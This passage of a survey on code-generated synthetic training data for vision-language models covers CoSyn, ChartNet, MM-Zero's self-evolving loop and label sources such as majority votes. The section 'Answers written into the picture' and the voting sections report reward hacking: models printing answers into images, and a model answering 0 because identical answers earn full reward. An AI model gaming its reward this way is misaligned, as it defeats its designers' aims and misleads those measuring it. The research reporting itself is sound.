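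Training on CoSyn's images gave a ChartQA score almost 19 points higher than training on the academic data, although nearly half of the academic images were also program-drawn charts, from FigureQA, DVQA and PlotQA. Drawing charts with code is therefore not enough to produce a gain this large. The older collections have fewer chart types, and their questions come from fixed templates. CoSyn's greater variety of charts and questions is the most likely reason for the difference.

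The benefit was uneven. Adding CoSyn to the other two sources raised the average score by 3.6 points, and almost half of that gain came from TableVQA, which has no training set of its own. AI2D and TextVQA gained 0.3 points or less. A model trained only on CoSyn did worse on both than one trained on the academic data. CoSyn worked best on test images that, like its own, were flat pages of text and figures.

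CoSyn also helped correct for a bias in ChartQA, where a language model wrote 73.9 per cent of the training questions but only half of the test questions, and people wrote the rest. Without CoSyn, the VLM scored 92.2 per cent on the machine-written test questions and 70.4 per cent on the human-written ones. With CoSyn, it scored 93.4 and 79.1 per cent, so nearly all the improvement was on the human-written questions.

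ChartQA is a fairly easy test of chart reading, though. *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026) points out that ChartQA's charts are often simple, with printed values that a model can read as text without using the axes. Some of CoSyn's gain may come from better reading of printed text.

### Seven thousand nutrition labels

A more practical use of CoSyn is to make data for a task that existing datasets don't cover. Yang and colleagues wrote NutritionQA, a test of 100 questions about photographs of nutrition labels, and found that open VLMs trained on millions of images did poorly on it. They then used CoSyn to generate about 7,000 examples with nutrition labels. A model instruction-tuned only on these examples beat most of the open VLMs, and a model trained on the full synthetic set matched GPT-4V.

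This is better evidence of transfer than a gain on more program-drawn images would be, because the test uses photographs. But the test has only 100 questions, so its margin of error is large. The model trained on all three sources scored 76 per cent, plus or minus about 8 points, when it reasoned before answering. The same model scored 62 per cent with short answers, so reasoning clearly helped. CoSyn's explanations are probably useful here, because some questions need several steps.

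On some other tests, reasoning lowered the score, partly because of strict marking. In one DocVQA example, the expected answer was "T-Th" and the model got no credit for "Tuesday to Thursday".

### Pointing at a screen

An AI agent that operates a computer has to know where to click, so it needs training examples with positions as answers. To make these, CoSyn has an LLM write a request, such as "point to the checkout button", and edit the image's code to draw a dot of a set colour in the right place. A script then finds that colour in the rendered image and records its coordinates, so the LLM doesn't have to estimate where the element will appear.

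Yang and colleagues made pointing data for 65,000 images this way. On ScreenSpot, a test of clicking on the right part of a screenshot, a model trained on this data scored 68.0 per cent. A model trained on 155,000 human-annotated images scored 68.5 per cent, and one trained on both sets scored 74.9 per cent. The model trained only on synthetic data did better than the one trained only on human annotations on text in mobile and web screenshots and on icons in desktop screenshots, but worse on mobile and web icons and on desktop text.

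*MolmoPoint* (Clark, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended CoSyn to whole screens. An LLM writes HTML that imitates a website, a desktop program or a phone app, and browser software records the exact box around every element. The LLM then writes five instructions that a user might give for each element. This produced 36,000 screenshots with 2 million marked points, about 54 per image.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder test with high-resolution screens, training on these screenshots raised one model's score from 30.4 to 52.3 per cent and another's from 36.4 to 60.2. The training also used higher image resolution, so the new data may not account for the whole gain. Neither model had previously trained on many examples that paired an instruction with a place to click, so both had a lot of room to improve. On the easier ScreenSpot-V2, the first model fell from 89.5 to 88.8 per cent and the second rose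 from 89.8 to 93.4.

### Starting from existing charts

CoSyn relies on an LLM to generate charts from scratch, while *ChartGen* (Kondic, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from real ones. A VLM wrote Python code to redraw each of 13,000 charts from ChartQA. A code-specialised LLM then rewrote each program about 20 times, changing the chart type, topic, data, style or plotting library. Removing failed programs and duplicate charts left 222,500 image–code pairs.

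The VLM that ChartGen uses is not very good at redrawing charts. In a separate test, GPT-4o scored six VLMs on how faithfully they reproduced a chart's data, and gave this one 0.50 out of 1. The mistakes do little harm, because ChartGen runs the code and pairs it with the resulting picture instead of the original chart, so the picture matches the code even where the code misstates the original.

ChartGen therefore draws on more than a model's knowledge. People chose the subjects, data and layouts of the 13,000 original charts, and some of those choices remain in the copies. The rewriting also adds variety. ChartQA has three chart types and ChartGen has 27. The average distance between CLIP embeddings rose from 0.24 to 0.38, but a measure of colour variety barely changed, from 2.03 to 2.06. Kondic and colleagues acknowledge that the data inherits biases from the two models.

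The ChartGen team didn't train a VLM on its dataset, but an overlapping team trained one on a larger successor, *ChartNet* (Kondic, Li and colleagues, 2026). They started from 150,000 charts and produced 1.5 million sets, each with an image, its code, a data table, a description and a question with a reasoned answer. They generated over a million examples a week on more than a hundred data-centre GPUs.

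About 77 per cent of ChartNet's programs ran. A VLM then flagged 36.5 per cent of the resulting pictures for faults such as overlapping text and cropped labels. People who examined 3,157 charts found readability problems in 14.9 per cent before filtering and 5.9 per cent afterwards. If that sample is representative, about two-thirds of the charts the filter discarded were fine. This wastes computing time, but replacing a chart takes little of it. At a rate of 5.9 per cent, almost 90,000 of the 1.5 million charts would still be faulty.

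Fine-tuning on ChartNet produced large gains on ChartNet's own test. At recovering a chart's data table, IBM's 2-billion-parameter Granite Vision rose from 53.8 to 70.3, and an updated 7-billion-parameter LLaVA rose from 17.0 to 58.8. GPT-4o, which also marked the answers, scored 46.7. But, as with Zhang and colleagues' test, the test charts came from the same pipeline as the training data, and both fine-tuned models had trained specifically for the task. On ChartMimic, an outside test in which models write code to reproduce a chart, Granite rose from 30.8 to 58.4 and LLaVA from 28.2 to 54.8. On ChartCap, which scores descriptions of real charts by how much their wording overlaps with reference descriptions, Granite rose from 1.6 to 12.4 and LLaVA only from 6.4 to 7.1.

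The ChartMimic gains may not carry over to harder charts. *RealChart2Code* (2026) found that open-weight models that scored around 85 per cent on simpler tests, including ChartMimic, scored below 25 per cent on complex charts of real data.

### From squares on black to photographs

ChartNet and CoSyn change many things at once, so their results don't show which property of the data matters. Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, isolated one property, balance. They chose a task simple enough to control fully, naming the region of a 3-by-3 grid that contains an object. A hand-designed program, with no LLM involved, drew one coloured shape on a black background in each image. It covered every combination of 10 shape-and-colour pairs, 2 sizes and 81 positions, producing 1,620 images, 1,296 of them for training. Every position appeared equally often and every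 label was correct.

For a real-world version, the researchers used COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. They asked where an object was whenever a photograph contained only one of its kind, which gave 161,086 training questions and 8,548 test questions. They also made a small COCO set of 1,296 questions, balanced by object position and type. The table shows percentage accuracy on the COCO test, where guessing would give 11%.

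| VLM | Before training | 1,296 synthetic | 1,296 balanced COCO | 161,086 COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30 | 43 | 67 | 0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45 | 65 | 64 | 26 |
| Molmo | 37 | 58 | 45 | 6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 39 | 60 | 61 | 20 |

Training on synthetic images of shapes on a black background improved all four models on photographs by 13 to 21 points. About 130 of these images were enough for most of the gain. Before training, the models did worst to the left and right of the centre. Qwen2-VL's biggest improvements came mostly where it had been weakest.

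Rizzoli and colleagues emphasise that the synthetic data beat the full COCO training set, but that comparison is weak. After training on full COCO, LLaVA-NeXT scored zero because it stopped producing any text, and Molmo often gave invalid answers. The researchers had kept the same training settings for a dataset 124 times as large, which may explain these failures better than the photographs do. The balanced COCO set is a fairer comparison. The four models averaged 59 per cent after training on it, compared with 57 after training on the synthetic set and 38 before training. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from balance, which photographs can provide too. The advantage of a program is that it can produce balanced data and correct labels with almost no extra work.

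More realistic scenes didn't reliably help. COCO photographs contain seven objects on average, so the researchers added three or five extra shapes to each synthetic image. With three extra shapes, LLaVA-NeXT's score on COCO rose from 42 to 54 per cent, but LLaVA-OneVision's fell from 65 to 60. CLIP, which they tested on its own as a fifth model, learned the synthetic task perfectly but didn't improve on photographs.

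These models could already recognise people and dogs in photographs. Training on the shapes taught them to name positions consistently, a much narrower skill than understanding a scene.

### Where code-drawn data falls short

The most common complaint about code-drawn charts is that they look alike. *BigCharts-R1* (2025) argues that charts from plotting tools with a narrow range of settings lack the diversity of real ones, and *ChartVerse* (2026) says synthetic charts are often simplistic and repetitive. Training on such charts can make a model worse. *ChartCap* (2025) cites a test in which LLaVA did worse after training on ChartLlama, an early synthetic set. ChartLlama had only about 7,800 charts, all from one plotting library, so the result is weak evidence about a set as large and varied as CoSyn.

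Researchers have tried several remedies. *BigCharts-R1* redraws real charts from code and discards the originals, much as ChartGen does. *ChartVerse* measures the complexity of charts and trains its generator to produce more complex ones. *Effective Training Data Synthesis for Improving MLLM Chart Understanding* (2025) combines several panels in one figure. Its charts were closer to those in research papers than other synthetic datasets' charts were, by a standard measure of distance between sets of images.

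Implausible data is harder to filter out. One of ChartNet's published examples is a chart with categories called "baby", "medium" and "war", with values of 10,000, 1,000 and 1,000,000. Another plots "item1" to "item6" by their "metric values". ChartNet's picture check covers visual faults, so a clearly drawn chart of nonsense can pass. A model can still practise reading an axis on such a chart, but the chart is less useful for learning to summarise because it has no sensible trend to explain. CoSyn requires real-world names, but the figures are still made up, so a VLM could learn a false number about a real company.

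The method still can't produce natural scenes, which is consistent with CoSyn's tiny gain on TextVQA's photographs. Yang and colleagues also note that specialised subjects may need custom prompts and tools from someone who knows the field, and that their data is only in English.

### Released models that use this data

Several developers report training on these datasets. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three open VLMs from the Allen Institute for AI, which also took part in CoSyn. Their training mixture includes CoSyn, its pointing data and 188,000 new examples that extend CoSyn to questions about several images at once. IBM used 191,823 rows of these multi-image examples for a model that turns images and text into embeddings for search, according to *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026). Kondic and colleagues link to another IBM model, Granite 4.0 3B Vision, that has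 been fine-tuned on ChartNet.

*MindVL* (2025), a report on a VLM trained on Huawei's Ascend chips, lists CoSyn's tables, sheet music, nutrition labels and pointing data among its training data. The 46,511 table examples make up 0.12 per cent of the instruction data, so CoSyn's effect on the finished model is probably small and would be hard to measure.

The Molmo2 report also states that its data involves no distillation from proprietary models, meaning that its models don't learn from the output of closed ones. This seems to conflict with the use of CoSyn, whose code and questions came from two closed models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. The statement may cover only the datasets that the Molmo2 team made itself.

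## Models that invent, draw and solve their own visual problems

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo produce charts to train LLaVA, and Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet do much of the same work for a smaller open VLM. In both cases, a stronger model made training data for a weaker one. MM-Zero, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) present in *Self-Evolving Vision Language Models for Structured Visual Understanding*, uses no stronger model. A single VLM invents a picture, writes the code to draw it and answers questions about the result, then trains on scores computed from its own attempts.

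The paper appeared at EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing. An earlier version from March 2026, with a different title, tested the method on three open-weight VLMs with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters.

### Three roles for one model

Li and colleagues start with three identical copies of a VLM. The Proposer describes a picture and writes questions about it, the Coder turns the description into drawing code, and the Solver answers the questions from the finished picture. The copies train one at a time, while the other two copies' weights stay fixed. Otherwise, the Proposer's problems could seem to get easier just because the Solver had improved. Once all three have trained, the next round begins with the improved copies.

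The Proposer's prompt requires a content type, a caption, an easy question and a hard question, with an answer to each question. The content type must be a data chart, diagram, geometry figure, timeline, map, table or "other". The caption must fully specify the picture and include at least three features from a list, such as several data series, annotations or a second panel. A reader should be able to find the easy answer directly in the picture. The hard question must take several steps and depend on at least one value that appears only in the picture, so that the Solver can't answer it from the wording alone.

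The Coder receives the caption and both questions with their answers. It writes SVG, a text format that lists shapes with their positions and sizes. Writing SVG is harder for a model than using Matplotlib, because the model has to calculate these values itself for every rectangle. The Coder can therefore draw a chart that doesn't match its caption, a mistake that a plotting library would mostly prevent.

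### One problem from caption to answer

Suppose the Proposer chooses a data chart and describes a bakery's sales from Monday to Friday, with blue bars for white loaves and orange bars for rye. The bakery sold 180 white loaves on Thursday, and a note beside that bar says a quarter of them went to schools. The easy question is how many white loaves the bakery sold on Thursday (180), and the hard one is how many of those did not go to schools (135).

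The Coder must now place the bars. If the horizontal axis lies 300 units below the top of the drawing and one unit stands for one loaf, Thursday's blue bar is a rectangle 180 units high. SVG measures positions downwards from the top, so the bar's upper edge belongs at 300 − 180 = 120. If the Coder put the edge at 180, the bar would extend 60 units below the axis. The Coder must also draw the scale, the labels and the note without letting them overlap.

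Ordinary software converts the SVG into an image file and abandons any drawing that takes more than 30 seconds. The Solver then receives the image with a question, but not the caption or the code. It is prompted to reason step by step and finish with a number, a word or a short phrase.

On the easy question, the loop can compare the Solver's answer with the Proposer's. A wrong answer may mean that the Solver misread the chart or that the Coder drew it badly. On the hard question, the loop can't trust the Proposer's answer, because the Proposer may have reasoned incorrectly. The loop therefore has the Solver answer several times and uses the most common answer as a pseudo-label, a model-produced answer that training treats as correct. If most attempts stop at the number of loaves sent to schools, the label will be 45 and the Solver will learn the wrong answer. In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution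 for Vision-Language Models*, Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that 24 per cent of the majority-vote labels they had people check were wrong.

### How the loop scores a problem

A good training problem has a legible picture and a question that the Solver can answer sometimes but not always. MM-Zero measures legibility by solvability, s, the share of the Solver's answers to the easy question that are correct. It measures difficulty from the hard question, using the Solver's agreement with itself, c, which is the share of its answers that match the most common one. The central part of the Proposer's reward is

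min(s, 0.5) + min(c, 1 − c).

The difficulty term, min(c, 1 − c), is zero when every answer agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half agree. The cap on solvability gives both parts the same maximum.

A Solver may give scattered answers to a hard question because the reasoning is difficult or because labels in the picture overlap, and the difficulty term doesn't distinguish between these causes. The easy question takes almost no reasoning, so failing it suggests a problem with the picture.

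In the bakery example, suppose the Solver answers each question five times. It gets the easy question right four times, so s = 0.8, and answers 135 to the hard question three times, so c = 0.6. The reward is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The table compares this chart with one that has "135 loaves stayed in the shop" printed on it and one so crowded that the Solver often misreads it.

| Chart | s | c | Reward with cap | Reward without cap |
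|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, with a hard question | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Hard answer printed on it | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Crowded | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With the cap, the chart that shows its answer gets the lowest reward. The crowded chart scores surprisingly high because the formula counts the Solver's uncertainty as difficulty, and the cap limits the clear chart's reward for legibility. The formula therefore discourages trivial problems more effectively than it discourages messy pictures.

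Other terms reward variety. One measures how widely the Proposer spreads its captions across the content types, so that it can't score highly by describing the same kind of chart every time. The Coder's training also takes into account whether its code produces an image.

### Learning from scores with GRPO

Both Zhang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a VLM to reproduce answers that came from another source. MM-Zero uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own outputs, each output receives a score, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

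A score on its own doesn't show whether an output was good, because some tasks are easier than others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) deals with this by having the model respond several times to the same prompt and comparing the responses with one another. If the n responses earn rewards r₁ to rₙ, response i has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / (std(r₁, …, rₙ) + ε),

where std is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Heakl and colleagues, who also use GRPO, limit how far a single step can move the model and add a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen copy.

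In MM-Zero, the Proposer and the Coder each get four attempts per prompt, and the Solver gets eight. Suppose the Proposer's four attempts led to the three charts in the table and one drawing that failed to render and scored 0. Leaving aside the variety terms, the rewards with the cap are 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0, with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.35. The clear chart gets an advantage of 1.0, the crowded one 0.7, the one with the printed answer −0.1 and the failed drawing −1.6. The Proposer becomes more likely to write captions like the one for the clear chart and slightly less likely to write ones that give the answer away.

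The same formula explains why the loop favors questions on which the Solver's answers disagree. If all eight answers match the label, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the Solver learns nothing from the question. If four match and four don't, the advantages are +1 for the matching answers and −1 for the others. Heakl and colleagues therefore drop any question that their model always or never answers correctly.

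A model can improve this way without being given correct answers, and one possible source of the improvement is voting. When a model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake, its most common answer is more reliable than a single attempt, and training on that answer makes single attempts more likely to match it. The other possible source is the rendering software, which computes exactly what image a piece of code produces. If a Coder places a label off the edge of the drawing, the label will be missing from the picture even if the model expected it to appear.

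### Scores after three and five rounds

Li and colleagues tested the Solver on ten existing benchmarks before training and after each round. The average score of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rose from 50.7 per cent to 54.1 after three rounds and 54.5 after five. (The text of the March version gives 56.6 for the fifth round, but the ten individual scores average 54.5.) The table shows seven of the benchmarks, in per cent. MMMU and its harder version, MMMU-Pro, contain university-level questions about images, MathVision uses competition problems, VisNumBench tests number sense, and HallusionBench is designed to detect models that answer without relying on the image.

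| Benchmark | Before training | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 55.8 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 61.9 |
| MMMU-Pro | 46.6 | 49.3 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| ChartQA | 76.9 | 78.9 | 79.6 | 80.8 |
| MathVision | 31.5 | 36.5 | 39.6 | 39.8 |
| MathVista | 67.7 | 67.7 | 67.2 | 67.8 |
| VisNumBench | 47.7 | 55.0 | 53.2 | 53.0 |
| HallusionBench | 72.8 | 72.1 | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| Average of all ten | 50.7 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 54.5 |

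All ten benchmarks come from outside the loop. About two-thirds of the three-round gain came in the first round. The MathVision score rose most, by 8.1 points over three rounds, while the score on MathVista, another visual mathematics test, did not change. Scores on four visual mathematics tests rose by about 4 points on average, which fits a loop that rewards problems with several steps of reasoning.

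The gain of 0.4 points between the third and fifth rounds is small enough to be noise. When the researchers scored the untrained 8B model a second time for a separate experiment, its average also differed by 0.4 points (50.3 instead of 50.7), and its MMMU score differed by 2.3. The later results do at least show that the loop hadn't started to make the model worse.

Xiaomi's MiMo-VL-7B gained more, with its average rising from 50.9 to 56.0 in three rounds. About a third of that increase came from HallusionBench, where its score rose from 55.0 to 71.3, almost entirely in the first round. HallusionBench asks yes-or-no questions, so the model was doing little better than guessing before training. The sudden jump may mean that the model learned to finish its answers in the expected form, rather than that its perception improved. Its average over the other nine tests rose by 3.9 points, close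 to the result for Qwen.

The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, rose from 50.2 to 53.4. At the start, only about 40 per cent of its drawings rendered, compared with 70 per cent for the two larger models, so it had fewer problems to learn from. Li and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more from the method. The evidence for this is weak, because the 4B model gained 3.2 points and the 8B model 3.4, and the one clearly larger gain was in a different developer's model. The team lacked the resources to test a model with around 38 billion parameters, which would have provided better evidence.

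Li and colleagues looked at ten pictures from each stage of the 8B model's training and found that the pictures changed along with the scores. The untrained model's drawings were so cluttered that many were nearly unreadable. After one round, the layout was better and the questions needed more reasoning, but the drawings often included the answers as annotations. By the third round, a typical hard question required reading a value off the vertical axis and applying a percentage printed elsewhere in the figure.

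### Answers written into the picture

The annotations in the first round's pictures are a mild case of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The Coder can easily do this because its prompt contains the answers to both questions, and it has to make the easy answer visible in the picture. Printing "180" above a bar is normal in a chart, but printing "135 loaves stayed in the shop" defeats the purpose of the question. A program that counts correct answers does not distinguish between the two.

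To see how much the cap on solvability matters, Li and colleagues removed it and trained the 8B model for three rounds with the same settings. They also ran a version that kept the cap but dropped the reward for varied content types. The averages over the ten benchmarks, in per cent, were:

| Version | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 50.7 | 53.0 | 53.1 | 54.1 |
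| No cap on solvability | 50.3 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 52.3 |
| No content-type reward | 50.3 | 51.7 | 51.3 | 49.4 |

Without the cap, the model improved by 2.0 points instead of 3.4 and gained nothing in the third round. Ten captions and their images from each round showed that this happened because the generated code put answers into the picture as text more and more often as training went on.

The bakery charts show how the cap prevents this. With the cap, the chart that printed its own hard answer had an advantage of −0.1, so training discouraged it. Without the cap, the four rewards become 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and the same chart's advantage rises to about +0.5, so training would encourage the shortcut. The advantage of the crowded chart, which at least challenged the Solver, drops from 0.7 to 0.1.

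Li and colleagues attribute the hacking to the Coder, but the cap they removed was part of the Proposer's reward. A Proposer that is rewarded more for easy problems can write captions that specify annotations, and a Coder that follows those captions will put the answers in the picture. Either role could have started the hacking, since each trains on problems that the other helped to make. The cap reduced the hacking but did not eliminate it, as the first round of the full version showed.

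### Too many histograms

Dropping the content-type reward did more damage. The average rose to 51.7 after one round, then fell to 49.4 after three, which is below the untrained model's score. In ten samples from the second and third rounds, the researchers found that the captions and images had narrowed to a few easy-to-draw kinds of picture, such as histograms.

The remaining reward has no term that favours histograms, but the way GRPO compares attempts does favour them. If a histogram renders nine times in ten, a map renders five times in ten, and either gets a reward of 0.9 when it renders, the histogram averages 0.81 and the map 0.45. Training therefore makes histograms more likely, even though maps that render are just as useful to the Solver. In the next round, the Proposer starts out proposing more histograms, and the Coder gets less practice at drawing anything else. According to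 Li and colleagues, the model was exploiting this shortcut from the first round, before the average had begun to fall.

Between the first and third rounds, the score on ChartQA fell from 76.9 to 68.8 per cent and that on MMSI, a test of spatial reasoning across several images, from 27.9 to 21.5. These two benchmarks account for about two-thirds of the fall in the average. The MathVision score rose from 32.6 to 34.6 over the same rounds. The drop on ChartQA is surprising, because the Solver had practised on little but histograms, which are charts. Training on too narrow a set of pictures can evidently make a model worse at closely related tasks, perhaps because the habits it learns from histograms don't suit other kinds of chart.

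This narrowing looks like model collapse, but here the cause is a reward rather than the gradual loss of rare cases through copying. *Decouple to Generalize* (2026) describes a similar problem in other models that train themselves, which exploit high-scoring patterns until their outputs lose variety and training becomes unstable. The paper attributes this to synthetic data with limited variety and to rewards that models give themselves.

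Both of MM-Zero's remedies address shortcuts that the researchers had already noticed. The cap deals with answers in the picture, and the content-type term deals with histograms but counts only the categories in the prompt. A Proposer that spread its captions evenly over all seven categories could still describe the same timeline every time it wrote a timeline caption. The researchers found these problems by looking at ten sample images per round, so they could have missed a rarer problem.

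### What "zero data" means

Li and colleagues call the method "zero-data self-evolution" in their abstract, which is accurate in the limited sense that nobody supplies images, questions or answers after the loop starts. But MM-Zero adds practice to what Qwen3-VL-8B and MiMo-VL-7B had already learned from large collections of images and text, much of it made by people. Before the first round, the SVG they wrote rendered 70 per cent of the time, and they could answer at least three-quarters of ChartQA's questions.

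People also decided what the model should practise. The prompt names charts, geometry, maps and tables, and it describes what makes a picture complex. Four of the ten benchmarks test visual mathematics and another tests charts, so the list of content types steers the model towards skills the benchmarks measure. No test question enters the loop, so this isn't cheating, but the list is still outside information. The histogram experiment shows how much such guidance matters, because the model did badly when it was no longer rewarded for using the whole list.

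Unlike similar methods, MM-Zero does not require collecting images. *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits one VLM into two roles, one that generates questions and one that answers them, but the questions are about existing images. Its supplement lists about 47,000 of these images from the web, including charts, medical scans, exam illustrations and driving scenes. The researchers discarded the original questions and answers that came with them. V-Zero, a similar method, also starts from a fixed collection of images.

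We can't tell from these scores whether training on invented pictures works better than training on real ones. When Heakl and colleagues ran VisPlay on Qwen3-VL-8B, its average over ten benchmarks rose by only 0.21 points, far less than MM-Zero's 3.4. But they were testing VisPlay as a rival to their own method, and they shared only one benchmark, MMMU, with Li and colleagues. On MMMU, VisPlay and MM-Zero both gained 2.5 points, MM-Zero after three rounds. A fair test would train the same model for the same number of steps on each kind of picture, then use the same benchmarks. Li and colleagues instead compare each model with itself before training.

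Real images also include subjects that code can't draw convincingly, such as X-rays, so the Solver won't get practice with those however many rounds it trains. Omni-Zero-Doc, a similar system, applies the same three roles to documents, which code can draw better, and adds several stages of automatic checks to the rewards.

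## Where the correct answers come from

On hard questions, MM-Zero takes the correct answer from a vote. Every method that generates pictures needs some source of labels, the answers that training treats as correct. Developers mainly use four:

| Source of the label | What it guarantees | How the label can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Values in the drawing code | The answer matches the program's data | The picture hides or distorts the data |
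| A vote among the model's own answers | The model gave this answer most often | The model has a favourite mistake |
| A calculation from the finished scene | The answer matches where the objects ended up | The evidence is out of view, or two answers fit |
| Approval by other models | Another model accepted or reproduced the answer | The models share a blind spot |

### Values in the drawing code

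An answer copied from the program's data matches the picture only if the code draws the data faithfully. Suppose a bar has a value of 120 but the code ends the axis at 100. The plotting library cuts the bar off at 100 without reporting an error, and the VLM trains on an answer of 120 that it can't read from the chart. If two lines have identical values, the second covers the first, so the label for "How many lines are there?" counts one more line than the picture shows.

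Filters miss some of these faults. For example, unreadable charts remained in ChartNet after filtering. Labels are more reliable when a program measures them from the rendered image, as CoSyn's script does for pointing data.

### When a vote is wrong

Voting needs neither code nor a second model, so it works for any question with a short answer. It helps only if the correct answer is the one the model gives most often. Suppose a solver reads a gauge correctly 40 per cent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong value. A vote of five is right when at least three answers are right, which has a probability of

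10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32.

The vote is therefore right about 32 per cent of the time, less often than a single answer. Adding votes lowers this further, to about 15 per cent with 25 votes. The result depends on whether the wrong answers match. If the same solver spread its mistakes evenly over six wrong values, a vote of five would be right about 60 per cent of the time, with ties broken at random.

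Training with GRPO then reinforces the mistake. If three of eight answers are right and five share the same error, the error becomes the label. The wrong answers get an advantage of +0.8 and the right ones −1.3, so the right answer becomes rarer and the next vote favours the error even more. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under idealised training, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1 whether or not that answer is correct.

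Some language models trained on text problems have come close to this end point. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model trained on competition mathematics problems so hard that nearly all its voted labels were wrong. Its answers increasingly agreed with one another while its accuracy fell to zero. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that gave 0 as its final answer to unrelated science questions, because identical answers always earn the full reward. On one question, it worked out the correct answer, 68.4 grams of sugar, but then answered 0.

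Loops that look for questions on which the model's answers only partly agree are especially likely to learn from wrong answers. MM-Zero rewards its Proposer for such questions, and VisPlay favours those that its solver is least sure about. A split vote suggests that the model has something to learn, but it is weak evidence about which answer is right. Heakl and colleagues cite estimates that the share of correct labels in VisPlay fell from 72 to 61 per cent over three rounds. In R-Zero, a similar system for text, it fell from 79 to 63 per cent. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder.

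Researchers have proposed safeguards, such as discarding uncertain labels or intervening when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. But the reward still depends on the model's own answers, as the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out.

Even so, training on votes often works, as it did for MM-Zero. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation based on text-only mathematics. Each training step combines many questions, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong labels that push the model in unrelated directions largely cancel out, while correct labels push in a common direction. If each label is wrong independently with probability ε, the expected update is

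(1 − 2ε) × (the update from correct labels).

When 30 per cent of the labels are wrong at random, the update is 40 per cent of its normal size but points the same way. The researchers confirmed that the direction stayed the same when they flipped 30 per cent of the labels at random, but it was lost when they flipped the same share by a rule based on response length. On all five models they tested, labels chosen by vote gave the same expected direction as correct labels, although a full training run on correct labels still gave a better final result.

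Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where many questions share an error, which is a particular risk with pictures. A VLM that misreads gauges with short needles will make the same kind of mistake on every such gauge, so the errors in its labels won't cancel out.

### Answers computed from a finished scene

*Spatial-Zero* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps MM-Zero's three roles but replaces the vote with a calculation. The Proposer describes an indoor or outdoor scene with four to eight objects and writes multiple-choice questions without answers. The Coder writes code to build the scene in Blender, a 3D graphics program, which then renders it from four viewpoints. The Solver receives only the four images and a question.

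Blender records the position and size of every object, so a fixed program, the Geometric Oracle, can check each question and compute its answer. The Oracle makes three main checks:

- **Constraints.** Objects must not collide, each must rest on a surface, and the relations that the Proposer required must hold.
- **Uniqueness.** Exactly one option must be true and the others clearly false. For "left of", the Oracle compares the objects' positions from the camera named in the question. A difference of at least 30 centimetres in the right direction counts as true, the same distance in the other direction counts as false, and anything in between is ambiguous. The margin is smaller for tabletop scenes.
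- **Visibility.** The Oracle tests up to 160 points on each object in the question. At least a tenth of them must be in view and unobstructed, and the visible part must span at least 10 pixels.

The label comes from the scene as built, not from the plan. If the Coder puts a lantern on the wrong side of a television, either the scene fails the constraint check or the label matches the lantern's actual position. In a code-drawn clock, the same kind of mistake would make the label wrong.

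After three rounds, Qwen3.5-4B's average over six tests of spatial reasoning rose from 47.78 to 50.53 per cent. Two larger models gained 3.23 and 2.11 points. To find out what the Oracle contributed, the researchers retrained the 4B model with parts of it removed:

| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 47.78 |
| Voted labels, all checks | 47.56 |
| No uniqueness check | 48.58 |
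| No visibility check | 48.78 |
| Geometric labels, all checks | 50.53 |

The voted labels matched the geometry 86.7 per cent of the time, but training on them left the model 0.22 points below its starting point. That difference is too small to show harm, but the whole gain disappeared even though only about one label in eight was wrong. The error rate was probably higher on the questions the model learned from, because GRPO learns only when votes are split, which is when the voted labels are least reliable.

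An answer can be correct in the code and still be bad for training. Without the visibility check, the labels still came from the geometry, but about a tenth of the accepted questions lacked enough visible evidence, and the gain fell from 2.75 points to 1.00. Removing the uniqueness check reduced the gain slightly more, although that version also used votes to choose a label when several options were correct.

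The full set of checks seems to work well. Two people tried to answer 200 accepted questions using only the images and the answer options. They judged 196 answerable, and their answers matched the Oracle's on 195 of those. Even with reliable labels, scores eventually peaked and then declined slightly. In a longer test, models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters peaked after one, two and three rounds respectively, though all three were still better at the end than before training.

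*SpatialEvo* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier system by a different team, takes its geometry from about 4,000 scans of real rooms. One VLM asks and answers the questions. An LLM picks out the objects and relations named in each question, and a program computes the correct answer from the scan, for example by measuring the distance between two objects.

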